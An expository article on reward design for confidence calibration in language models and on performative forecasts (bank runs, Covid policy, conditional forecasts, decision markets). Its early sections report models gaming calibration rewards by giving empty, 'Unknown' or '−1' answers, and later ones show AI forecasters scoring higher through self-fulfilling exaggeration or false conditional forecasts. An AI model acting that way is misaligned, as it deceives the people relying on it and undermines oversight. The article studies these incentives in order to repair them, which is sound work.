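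Any positive weights work, provided the total stays finite. Equal weights give a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Weights of 2(1 − t), which count low thresholds more, give exactly RLCR's reward. Every reward that meets the three conditions comes from some choice of weights, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones. The amount for right answers must be at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

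Rewards that meet the conditions can still penalise overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the BigMath collection of maths problems with several of these rewards. The model's average confidence ended up 18 percentage points above its accuracy with a reward that penalised overconfidence especially lightly, 2 points above with RLCR's reward, and 4 points below with one that penalised overconfidence more heavily.

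### What models did when giving up paid

Models do not always learn to give up when the reward makes that optimal. The clearest failures came from removing the correctness bonus. Damani and colleagues continued training a model already trained for accuracy, using only the squared gap between its stated confidence and correctness. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero, and its calibration error also fell to zero.

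Applying the same reward only to the analysis and confidence, and leaving the answer out of the update, restored most of the model's usefulness. Accuracy was then 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. Because training can no longer change the answer, the event being forecast is fixed again, and the model can raise its score only by improving its forecast. But this also means training can't improve the answers, and calibration was worse than with RLCR.

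Adding the bonus to a log score gave mixed results. In a toy task, Damani and colleagues showed a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The model trained with RLCR's reward was right 34.4% of the time. The model trained with the log score answered "−1", which is not one of the options, on nearly every question and was never right. The prompt included an instruction to answer "−1" with zero confidence if very unsure, which made this strategy easy to discover.

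On HotpotQA, the log score did not cause such a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with RLCR, and calibration error was 0.07. However, these figures come from test questions that included both relevant paragraphs. Training also included questions with paragraphs missing, where the model was less likely to be right and had more to gain from giving up.

Tan and colleagues did find the failure on ordinary datasets. They trained three small models with rewards that make giving up optimal and with rewards that don't, again without GRPO's division. The table shows the share of correct answers. In the last three rows, one or both relevant paragraphs were missing from two thirds of the questions.

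| Model and questions | Correctness only | Minus squared gap | Minus twice the squared gap | Plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, modified HotpotQA | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, modified HotpotQA | 43.7% | 41.7% | 37.0% | 33.3% |
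| Gemma 4 E2B, modified HotpotQA | 39.8% | 41.9% | 29.8% | 42.0% |

The results for Qwen 2.5 fit the theory well. Its accuracy collapsed or fell sharply on the two datasets where its chance of being right was usually below the break-even values of 0.5 and 0.65, and barely changed on the two where it was right about two thirds of the time. The losses were also concentrated on harder questions. With the doubled squared gap on modified HotpotQA, its accuracy fell by 16% in relative terms when both relevant paragraphs were present and by 54% when both were missing. Gemma 4 is an exception, because it kept its accuracy with the log score, which gives the stronger incentive to give up, but lost a quarter of it with the doubled squared gap.

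Whether a model finds the exploit probably depends on what it already tends to say, because a policy gradient can reinforce only answers that the model samples. If the model occasionally says "Unknown" with low confidence, and this gets more reward than its sincere attempts, the update makes that reply more common. Some of the trained models did end up giving replies like "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is honest because "Unknown" is not the right answer.

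Calibration figures therefore can't reveal the problem. On modified HotpotQA, the Qwen 2.5 model trained with the log score had a lower calibration error than the one trained with RLCR's reward (0.024 versus 0.064), but answered less than a quarter as many questions correctly. A developer has to check accuracy as well, preferably on easy and hard questions separately, because general improvement during training can hide that the model is giving up on some questions.

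The log score can be made safe by limiting how low the confidence can go. Tan and colleagues had models state whole numbers from 0 to 100 and mapped these to confidences no lower than about 0.5%. They then reduced the weight on the log score to about 0.19, so that a right answer earns slightly more than a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. On modified HotpotQA, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for all three models.

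A reward that passes the test can still leave a model reluctant to guess. Before training, Qwen 3 declined to answer 13% of the modified HotpotQA questions, as judged by another language model. Training on correctness alone reduced this to 3%, but RLCR's reward left it at 13%. This is likely because p² is nearly flat near zero, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains almost nothing over declining. Reluctance to guess may be welcome in an assistant, but it helps explain why the model trained with RLCR answered slightly fewer questions correctly than the one trained on correctness alone.

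### Several answers at once

A single answer with a confidence leaves out the model's probabilities for other answers. A doctor with incomplete information may want three possible diagnoses, each with its own probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to this case. The model gives several different answers and a confidence for each, and its reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap.

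Averaging the squared gaps strengthens the incentive to try. When there are three answers, each answer that has probability p of being right and is reported with confidence p adds (2p + p²)/3 to the expected reward. At p = 0.1 this is 0.07, compared with 0.01 under the original RLCR.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, modified HotpotQA and programming tasks. They compared its sets of answers with repeated samples from a model trained by ordinary RLCR to give one answer. The average number of right answers per set rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on diagnosis, from 0.22 to 0.27 on HotpotQA and from 0.89 to 1.38 on programming. The confidences were also better calibrated for each set as a whole. But on diagnosis, the model's first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward counts a right answer equally wherever it appears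 in the set, so it doesn't favor putting the best answer first.

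## A public forecast of a bank run

A model that rates its own answers can change the event it forecasts by changing the answer. A public forecast can also change the event it predicts if people read the stated probability and act on it. If depositors read that a bank will probably fail, some will withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. Strictly proper scores no longer guarantee honesty when the report affects the outcome in this way.

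Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper prints the probability r, the true chance of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The table gives this chance for several reports, along with the expected quadratic score.

| Report | Chance of a run once readers react | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
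| 0 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.910 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 0.812 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 | 0.853 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

A report of 0.3 calms depositors and brings the chance of a run below 0.3, while a report of 0.8 alarms them and pushes the chance above 0.8. Only reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 match the chance they bring about. These fixed points of f are the only honest reports, because an honest report equals the forecaster's belief given that the report is made.

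Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the study of such forecasts its current name in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. In their main example, a lender predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the term for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts.

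A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score once its own effect is counted. In the bank example, the optimal report is 1, which scores 0.946. This report is not a fixed point, because the true chance of a run is then only 0.946. With the log score, the best report is about 0.97, and the true chance is about 0.94. Under either score, the AI does best by overstating the chance of a run and making one very likely, although it could have truthfully reported 0.1.

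### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some forecasting problems have no honest answer. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds one half. In their example, the outbreak happens if and only if there is no distancing. A forecast above one half makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast can match the true chance.

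A strictly proper score still ranks the reports. Under the quadratic score, the best report is exactly 0.5, which scores 0.75 and lets a large outbreak happen. A report of 0.51 would have prevented the outbreak but scored 0.74, only 0.01 less.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that problems like this make reliable economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction*, a survey (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), describes the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published in 1954, at about the same time as Herbert Simon. They showed that at least one accurate public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. A graph of the true chance against the forecast starts on or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, because a chance can't be below 0. It ends on or below the diagonal because a chance can't be above 1. If the graph has no jumps,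 it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The Covid example has no such point because policy changes abruptly at a forecast of one half. If the chance of an outbreak instead fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 0.4 to 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

Randomising can help even when the response jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can pass a broad set of calibration tests however abruptly people react, and can learn to do so from a reasonable amount of data. In the Covid example, the forecaster could flip a coin each season to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. Outbreaks would then happen in half of all seasons, matching the average forecast. But an outbreak would follow every forecast of 0.49 and no forecast of 0.51, so anyone who checked the two forecasts separately would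 see that both were miscalibrated.

Another escape is to forecast the outbreak separately with and without distancing, which works if the forecast affects the outbreak only through that decision.

### Choosing among accurate forecasts

The bank example combines two separate problems. The first arises even if the AI reports only fixed points. It then has three honest reports to choose from, and it has a reason to prefer those with higher scores. The quadratic score of an honest report p is 1 − p(1 − p), so 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.91, while 0.6 scores 0.76.

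No strictly proper score can give 0.6 the highest expected score of the three fixed points. An honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the probability, so its value at 0.6 is below the straight line joining its values at 0.1 and 0.9, and at least one of those two values must be higher. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never has the highest expected score among them.

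The tie between 0.1 and 0.9 means that an AI restricted to fixed points would have no incentive to favour either the bank's survival or a run. A small change in the example would give the AI an incentive to favour the run. If the lowest accurate forecast were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would score 0.84, and the AI would do better by reporting 0.9. That report would be honest, because readers acting on it would raise the probability of a run to 0.9.

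Researchers disagree about whether this preference is a defect. In most work on performative prediction, the performatively optimal forecast is the goal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to improve a forecast: learning existing patterns and steering people towards more predictable behaviour. Perdomo shows that accuracy alone can be worth very little, because a forecaster can satisfy every calibration test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

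Suppose that each student's chance of graduating ends up equal to whatever the school predicts. Predicting 50% for everyone is accurate, but it scores only 0.75 and gives no information about who will graduate. Predicting 100% for everyone scores 1 and is far better for the students, but predicting 0% for everyone also scores 1. Steering outcomes through predictions can therefore do good, but a scoring rule is a poor guide to which outcome to choose, because it measures how predictable an outcome is regardless of whether it is desirable.

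Oesterheld and colleagues have a more practical reason for using fixed points as their standard of honesty. A reader can't base a decision on a report that may differ from the true chance by an unknown amount. They accept that other things matter too, and would ideally want an AI forecaster that doesn't consider how to influence the world at all.

### One accurate forecast, and a false one that scores higher

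The second problem is that the best report may not be a fixed point, even when there is only one. Suppose the true chance of a run is 0.56 + 0.2r, where r is the forecast. The only accurate report is 0.70, since 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.70.

Substituting this chance into the expected quadratic score gives 0.44 + 0.92r − 0.6r², which is highest at r = 0.92/1.2 ≈ 0.77. The next table splits the loss into unpredictability and error, the two terms from the first section.

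| Report | True chance | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.7900 |
| 0.77 | 0.714 | 0.2042 | 0.0031 | 0.7927 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0256 | 0.7820 |

A slight exaggeration lowers the forecaster's expected loss. If the forecaster raises the report from 0.70 by a small amount d, the true chance of a run rises by 0.2d, which makes the event more predictable and reduces the expected loss by about 0.08d. The report is now too high by 0.8d, which adds a penalty of the square of that error, 0.64d². When d is small, d² is much smaller than d, so the reduction exceeds the penalty. The expected loss is lowest at d ≈ 0.067.

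The arithmetic is the same as in a biased-coin example that Perdomo and colleagues used to show that a performatively optimal model can differ from a stable one. They call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. When a forecaster may report any probability and is scored by a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

A weak incentive to misreport can still produce a large error. In this example, overstating the chance by 5 points gains the forecaster less than 0.003 in expected score, which a careless forecaster might not notice. Now suppose the true chance is 0.255 + 0.5r, so that the accurate report is 0.51. The expected quadratic score is then 0.745 + 0.01r, which is highest at r = 1. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting certainty, which scores only 0.005 more than the accurate report and overstates the true chance,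 then 75.5%, by more than 24 points.

### Why the best report is almost never accurate

The reasoning about small exaggerations applies to every smooth strictly proper score. Recall that the honest forecaster's expected score traces a bowl-shaped curve G, and that a report r earns the height of the tangent at r, measured at the true chance. The expected score of a public forecast is therefore

G(r) + g(r) · (f(r) − r),

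where g is the slope of G. Write g′ for the rate at which that slope changes, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and f′ for the rate at which the true chance responds to the report. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for a best report strictly between 0 and 1:

r − f(r) = f′(r) · g(r)/g′(r).

The left side is the error. On the right, f′ is the forecaster's influence, the slope g is the reward for making the event more likely, and the curvature g′ is the penalty for inaccuracy. For the quadratic score, g(r)/g′(r) is r − ½, so the error in the first example is 0.2 × (0.767 − 0.5) ≈ 0.053.

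An accurate report makes the left side zero, so the right side must be zero too. Either the forecast has no influence at exactly that report, or the curve G is flat there, which for the quadratic and log scores happens only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that the best report is an accurate one strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. An accurate report of 0 or 1 can still be best, for example when forecasting that the bank will certainly fail guarantees that it does.

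Under the formula, the forecaster exaggerates when the public moves towards the forecast and understates when it moves away. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models elections in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and so pulls the true chance back towards one half. If a candidate would have an 80% chance without a published forecast, a public forecast of about 73% would be accurate. But the forecaster gets the highest quadratic score by publishing 68%, which leaves the true chance at 76%, because understating the lead keeps the result more predictable.

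### How large the errors can be

The same formula limits the error. Let L be the largest change in the true chance per unit change in the report. The best report is then off by at most L times the largest value of g/g′, which is 0.5 for the quadratic score and about 0.22 for the log score. If changing the forecast moves the true chance by at most a tenth as much, the best report is off by at most 5 percentage points under the quadratic score and about 2 under the log score.

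Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits numerically for two outcomes, where the true chance rises linearly with the report. For influences up to 0.5, the error reached the limit for some accurate forecast under both scores. With stronger influence, the largest error shrinks again, because reports can't go beyond 0 or 1 and the true chance follows the report more closely.

A report can have a small error and still be far from the only accurate report. Suppose the true chance of a run is 0.024 + 0.97r for reports r up to 0.8, and stays at 0.8 for higher reports. The only accurate report is 0.8, which scores 0.84. A report of 0 makes the true chance 2.4%, so it is nearly correct, and it scores 0.976. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper score, the distance between the best-scoring report and the only accurate one can approach 1 as the report's influence on the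 true chance approaches one for one.

They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score. For each outcome, they drew a random distribution for what would happen if the forecaster assigned that outcome a probability of 1. For less confident reports, they mixed the five distributions in proportion to the reported probabilities. They created 1,000 worlds this way and dropped 52 in which the search for the best report took more than two minutes.

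In the remaining 948 cases, the mean error was 0.100, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps between reported and true probabilities. Overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7 gives an error of about that size. The error exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases and was below 0.042 in another quarter. It tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the accurate forecast was farther from giving all five outcomes equal probabilities (0.41).

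These figures show that substantial errors don't require a contrived response function. They don't estimate the errors in real forecasts, because influence in the random worlds was strong, averaging about 0.56. Few published forecasts are likely to shift an event's probability by more than half the change in the forecast.

### A score that shrinks the error

Since the error depends on g/g′, a designer can reduce it by choosing a curve whose bend is large relative to its slope. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. Its slope is e^(Kp) and its bend is K times that, so g/g′ is 1/K everywhere and the error is at most L/K. In the example with a true chance of 0.56 + 0.2r, setting K = 20 gives a best report of 0.7125 and a true chance of 0.7025. This reduces the error from 5 percentage points to 1, and a larger K would reduce it further.

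The stakes vary enormously with the forecast. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to the bend, K times e^(Kp). With K = 20, the penalty for the same misreport is about nine million times as large when the event has a 90% chance as when it has a 10% chance. A human forecaster would earn a fortune for care at 90% and almost nothing at 10%. Training a model on such a score would put little pressure on it to learn about events with low probabilities.

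Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any other score with the same guarantee, the variation in stakes must grow at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between 25% and 75%. If influence can be as strong as one for one, then by their formula the stakes must vary at least sevenfold in that range for an error below 1 point, and more than a thousandfold for an error below half a point.

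The exponential score also favours some fixed points over others. Because its curve always rises with p, it gives the highest score to the accurate forecast that makes the event most likely. In the original bank example, that is the 90% chance of a run. If a designer applied the score to the bank's survival instead, the AI would favour the fixed point at 0.1, where a run is unlikely. But this amounts to rewarding the AI for keeping the bank safe, and the designer has to know in advance which outcome is better.

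With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error as small as the designer wishes. Suppose the newspaper's AI assigns probabilities to a run, a takeover by a rival, and neither, and its score is exponential in the reported chance of a run. This score puts almost no weight on how the remaining probability is split between a takeover and neither. If talk of a takeover frightens depositors, the AI can overstate the chance of a takeover to make a run more likely.

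A different score would move this weak direction but could not remove it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with contour lines, each of which joins reports that have the same expected score when they are accurate. Every score has a nearly straight stretch of contour away from the edges of the space of possible reports. Moving a report along that stretch loses the forecaster little expected score compared with what it gains if the true probabilities respond by moving to a higher contour. Their construction guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the influence when influence is small. The theorem rules out a perfect score for three outcomes but leaves open how good the best practical one could be.

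### Audits and repeated outcomes

Instead of changing the score, a payer can penalise misreporting directly. Chan adds audits to a model in which the true chance drifts towards the forecast. Let p be the chance without any influence and α the strength of the drift, so that the true chance is αr + (1 − α)p. The expected audit penalty is (k/2)(r − p)², where k combines the fine with how easily an audit detects a given gap. Provided that k exceeds 4α − 2, the best report under the quadratic score is

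p + α(2p − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.2, this is the example with a true chance of 0.56 + 0.2r. Without audits the formula gives 0.77, and with k = 2 it gives 0.725. Larger fines bring the report closer to 0.70, but Chan proves that no finite fine makes it exactly honest unless p is one half.

The reason is again that a smooth penalty is flat at its lowest point, so a small exaggeration adds almost no penalty. A penalty proportional to the gap, not its square, would grow steadily from the first exaggeration. In the example, a penalty of 0.08 times the gap would be enough to make 0.70 the best report, because the gain from exaggerating initially grows at that rate.

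Chan's own repair is to pay the forecaster a fixed amount and rely on audits alone. With no score to gain, the forecaster does best by avoiding the fine. Both versions require an auditor who can tell how far a report is from p, but an auditor with that information could work out p and would have little need for a forecaster. In practice, an audit might examine a forecaster's notes or internal documents for signs of a different private estimate. Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A fixed payment also gives the forecaster no reason to learn more about the event.

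Boeken and colleagues found a repair that needs no auditor, but it does need more than one outcome for each forecast. Their idea is to estimate the squared error (p − r)² by itself, without the predictability term. For two independent events with the same chance p and the same published forecast r, their estimate reduces to

(X₁ − r)(X₂ − r),

where each X is 1 if that event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected value of each factor is p − r, so the expected value of the product is (p − r)². A forecaster who wants to keep this number low gains nothing by making events predictable. Every fixed point has an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster would also be indifferent between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in the bank example. This removes both problems, although indifference still doesn't protect the bank.

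A lender could use this method by giving the same forecast to many similar applicants and observing how many defaulted. The newspaper could not, because it has only one bank and one outcome to observe. The events must also be independent once the forecast is issued. If the applicants all default in a recession and all repay otherwise, X₁ and X₂ are always equal, the product becomes the ordinary squared gap, and the incentive to make outcomes predictable returns in full.

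### Forecasts that may have changed events

Documented cases are easier to find than proof that a prediction influenced events. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a 2020 blog post, collects several cases but describes some of them as speculative.

The clearest self-defeating forecast on the list concerns Ebola. In the summer of 2014, forecasters projected that, without further intervention, there might be 1.4 million cases by early 2015. The epidemic turned out far smaller, but this did not show that they were wrong, because there was an international response. Later accounts credited the projection with helping to trigger that response. The evidence for this is testimony about why people acted. Governments had other reasons to respond, including the deaths already taking place, and nobody can observe what they would have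 done without the projection.

A case from 2017 has better timing data but a less important outcome. An unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll, probably fabricated, in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. The next day, trading on her race in the betting market PredictIt was the heaviest of the year so far. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70. This is fairly good evidence that a published number can move other people's forecasts. The evidence that the poll affected the race is weaker. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a "hard look" at running, but he may have been considering it anyway.

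The post also suggests that confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of her supporters at home. It notes that the Democratic vote rose from about 66 million in 2016 to 81 million in 2020, but Donald Trump's vote also rose, from 63 million to 74 million, so these totals don't isolate the effect of forecasts. James Comey's account is more specific evidence. Shortly before the 2016 election, Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win had been a factor in that decision. This supports the idea that expectations can influence decisions, but it doesn't show how much any published forecast contributed to his expectations.

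A forecaster's accuracy record does not show whether the forecasts influenced the outcomes. Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can come true and still have changed the winner, because voters' reactions can create a second fixed point on the other side of 50%. Measuring the influence would require comparing similar groups of voters who did and did not see the forecast.

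## Forecasts that guide a choice between actions

In the Covid example, no single forecast could be accurate, but two separate forecasts, 0 with social distancing and 1 without it, stay correct whatever the government does after reading them. A set of forecasts with one for each possible action is called a conditional forecast.

Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast also affects the outcome other than through the action, such as by frightening people into staying at home, people could react in a way that again makes every possible forecast inaccurate. The actions also need to be specified in enough detail. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order there. The forecaster can still influence the outcome by predicting a disappointing meal, which steers the diner towards a cheap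 dish.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed collecting conditional forecasts through decision markets. A manager choosing between two developers would open a market for each one on whether that developer would finish the project on time if hired. The manager would hire the developer with the better odds and cancel all trades in the other developer's market.

### A false forecast that nobody can check

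Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie. Suppose a company will launch either product A, which has a 0.5 chance of success, or product B, which has a 0.25 chance. The forecaster knows these chances, and the company launches whichever product has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the company launches A and the expected quadratic score is 0.75. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the company launches B, and the expected score rises to 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.81. With the log score, the same lie raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

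The lie halves the company's chance of success, and the company can't detect it from the results. The company never launches A, so nothing tests the forecast of 0.2, and the forecast for B is accurate. A forecaster who did this a hundred times would have an excellent calibration record on the products the company launched.

The predictability term again causes the problem. The company wants the action with the higher chance of success, but the score rewards the forecaster for a chance far from one half. For two actions and any strictly proper score that treats success and failure alike, the two prefer different actions exactly when the chances of success add up to less than 1. With chances of 0.9 and 0.5, both prefer the first action. With 0.7 and 0.2, the forecaster prefers the second, because its failure is easier to predict than the first one's success.

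In Hudson's medical example, a patient in intensive care has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to provide the care, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.84. If the forecaster falsely claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it, the patient very probably dies as forecast, and the expected score rises to 0.91.

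*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a further problem with decision markets. Traders in these markets earn the improvement in score over the previous forecast, so they can gain by steering the decision toward an option the market has misjudged, whether or not it is the more predictable one. Suppose the market gives the first developer a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second 80%, while a trader believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If the trader only corrects the first forecast, the manager still hires the second developer and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes the second forecast below 70%, the manager hires the first developer and the trader expects to gain 0.01 under the quadratic score.

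### Why a better score is not enough

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score, meaning one that doesn't depend on which outcomes are good, can both lead the company to its best action every time and strictly reward an accurate forecast for that action. Their proof assumes that there is one forecaster and that the company always takes the action with the best forecast.

With a yes-or-no outcome, dropping the score's symmetry is enough. If the company adds one point for success to the quadratic score, an honest forecaster who gives success a probability of p expects a score of 1 + p², which always rises with p. The forecaster then expects 1.25 if the company launches A and 1.06 if it launches B. Apart from a constant, this is the reward that RLCR uses to stop models from giving deliberately wrong answers, and it works for the same reason.

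That repair relies on knowing how the company decides. Suppose A has a 50% chance of success and B has 90%, but the board regards any forecast above 85% as hype and responds by launching A. An honest forecast of 90% for B then leads to the launch of A and an expected quadratic score of 0.75. A forecast of 85% gets B launched and has an expected score of about 0.91. Here the false forecast is about the action the board takes, and it helps the board by leading it to launch the option more likely to succeed.

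Boeken and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a broader impossibility theorem. They consider ordinary scores, which depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken. No such score encourages accurate forecasts under every way of choosing an action, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The theorem covers decision-makers who choose deterministically and those who give every action some chance of being chosen. It requires only that a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can outscore an honest forecast of a harder one, as it can under the quadratic and log scores.

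The known fixes therefore change the decision or the information used to calculate the payment. The table shows the forecaster's expected payment in the first example, where A has a 0.5 chance and B has a 0.25 chance.

| Payment | Both reports honest | A reported as 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score alone | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Random choice, with the score divided by the probability of the chosen action | 1.56 | 1.47 |
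| One share in the product's success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Own score minus the score of an honest rival | 0 | −0.09 |
| Minus the estimated squared error | 0 | 0 |

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues have the company give every action some probability, draw one at random, and divide the score by the probability of the action drawn. Suppose it launches A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. An honest forecaster then expects

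0.9 × (0.75/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.81/0.1) = 0.75 + 0.81 = 1.56.

The probabilities cancel, so whatever odds the company sets, the forecaster expects the sum of two ordinary quadratic scores, one for each product, and gains nothing by influencing the decision. Reporting 0.2 for A lowers the expected score by 0.09, the square of the error. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

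Honesty can be every forecaster's single best strategy only if each action has a positive probability of being taken. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the company will certainly not take, they expect the same payment for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ.

The scheme becomes more expensive as the choice becomes less random. It multiplies the score by 100 for an action with a 1% chance of being chosen, and Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case payment grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. They also work out how small that probability can be under a fixed budget. If the ordinary score can reach 1 and the company can afford to pay 20, each action needs a probability of at least 5%. With ten actions, the best one can have a probability of at most 55%.

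Rare, large payments also bring back the distortions caused by curved utility, since the cancellation holds only for a forecaster who values every point equally. The company must also act on the result of the draw, and Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who has just learned which developer is faster is unlikely to hire the slower one because of a random number. The company can set its probabilities after reading the forecasts instead of announcing them in advance, as long as the forecasters trust that every action will have some chance of being chosen and that the company will reweight the scores correctly.

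For a model in training, the main difficulty is getting enough data, because an action with a tiny probability appears in very few examples. The method has worked in simulations where random exploration has few drawbacks. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used strictly proper decision scores to train several agents whose combined information guided a repeated choice between actions. Their earlier paper, *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), adapts decision markets to contract trading, the form most prediction markets take.

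### Paying with a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that always takes the action that looks best. They propose giving the expert who advises it a stake in its success. Suppose product A would succeed with probability 0.5 and product B with probability 0.25. A share that pays 1 if the launched product succeeds is then worth 0.5 if the company launches A and 0.25 if it launches B, so the expert wants the company to launch A.

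The company can also learn how good the expert thinks A is by selling shares at a rising price. Suppose the price per share starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 as the expert buys up to one full share. An expert who thinks a share is worth 0.5 stops buying when the price reaches 0.5, having paid 0.125 for half a share worth 0.25, an expected profit of 0.125. If the company launched B, the expert would buy only a quarter of a share and expect a profit of about 0.03. The company therefore learns the expected value of the best action from the purchase, and the expert has no reason to recommend a worse one. With a yes-or-no outcome, the expert's profit is the quadratic score plus a bonus for success, rescaled.

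When there are more than two outcomes, the company can't learn much else this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that always encourages the best recommendation can't strictly reward honesty about any other feature of the chosen action's outcomes, such as their variance. For example, suppose A pays the company 1 or nothing with equal chances, and B always pays 0.48. The company should choose A. If the company gives the expert a full share plus 0.2 times a quadratic score, the expert expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 from A and 0.48 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 from B, so it recommends B. Reducing the weight on the score to 0.02 would fix this case, but the expert would still recommend B if it paid 0.499.

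Boeken and colleagues point out that the company can safely add a proper score with a small weight if it knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than that weight. The expert then has a strict incentive to give the full set of probabilities for the chosen action. They suggest that such a gap is plausible for high-risk, high-reward choices such as a risky operation.

When the company consults several experts, it must not let any of them profit from its failure, so it can't let them bet against its shares. It also has to give up an attractive feature of prediction markets, which pay traders for moving the forecast towards the truth. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, the company must pay the same for two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value, even if one changes its decision and the other changes nothing.

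The greatest difficulty is that the decision-maker must say what it values and measure it afterwards. This is easy for a firm that cares only about its share price, but much harder for a government weighing deaths against lost schooling. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail if an action changes what the decision-maker wants or whether they can report it truthfully, since an expert paid according to reported satisfaction would benefit from either. Asking only for a recommendation doesn't avoid this, because the expert's payment must still match the decision-maker's preferences.

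### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution doesn't require the decision-maker to choose at random or to state what they value. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each earns their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. ELF and RLOO use the same difference for other purposes. If two forecasters know the true chances and report honestly, each expects 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 when the company launches A and 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 when it launches B. Launching the more predictable product raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from steering the company towards it.

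Honesty also has to be the only stable arrangement for the action that the company takes, and this depends on how the company treats disagreements. Hudson's main theorem uses an optimistic rule, under which the company believes the most favourable forecast for each action. The proof rules out two kinds of lie:

- Suppose both forecasters report 0.2 for A. The company launches B and both expect 0. But either of them could report 0.5 for A instead. The company would believe it and launch A, and the honest forecaster would gain 0.09 at the other's expense.
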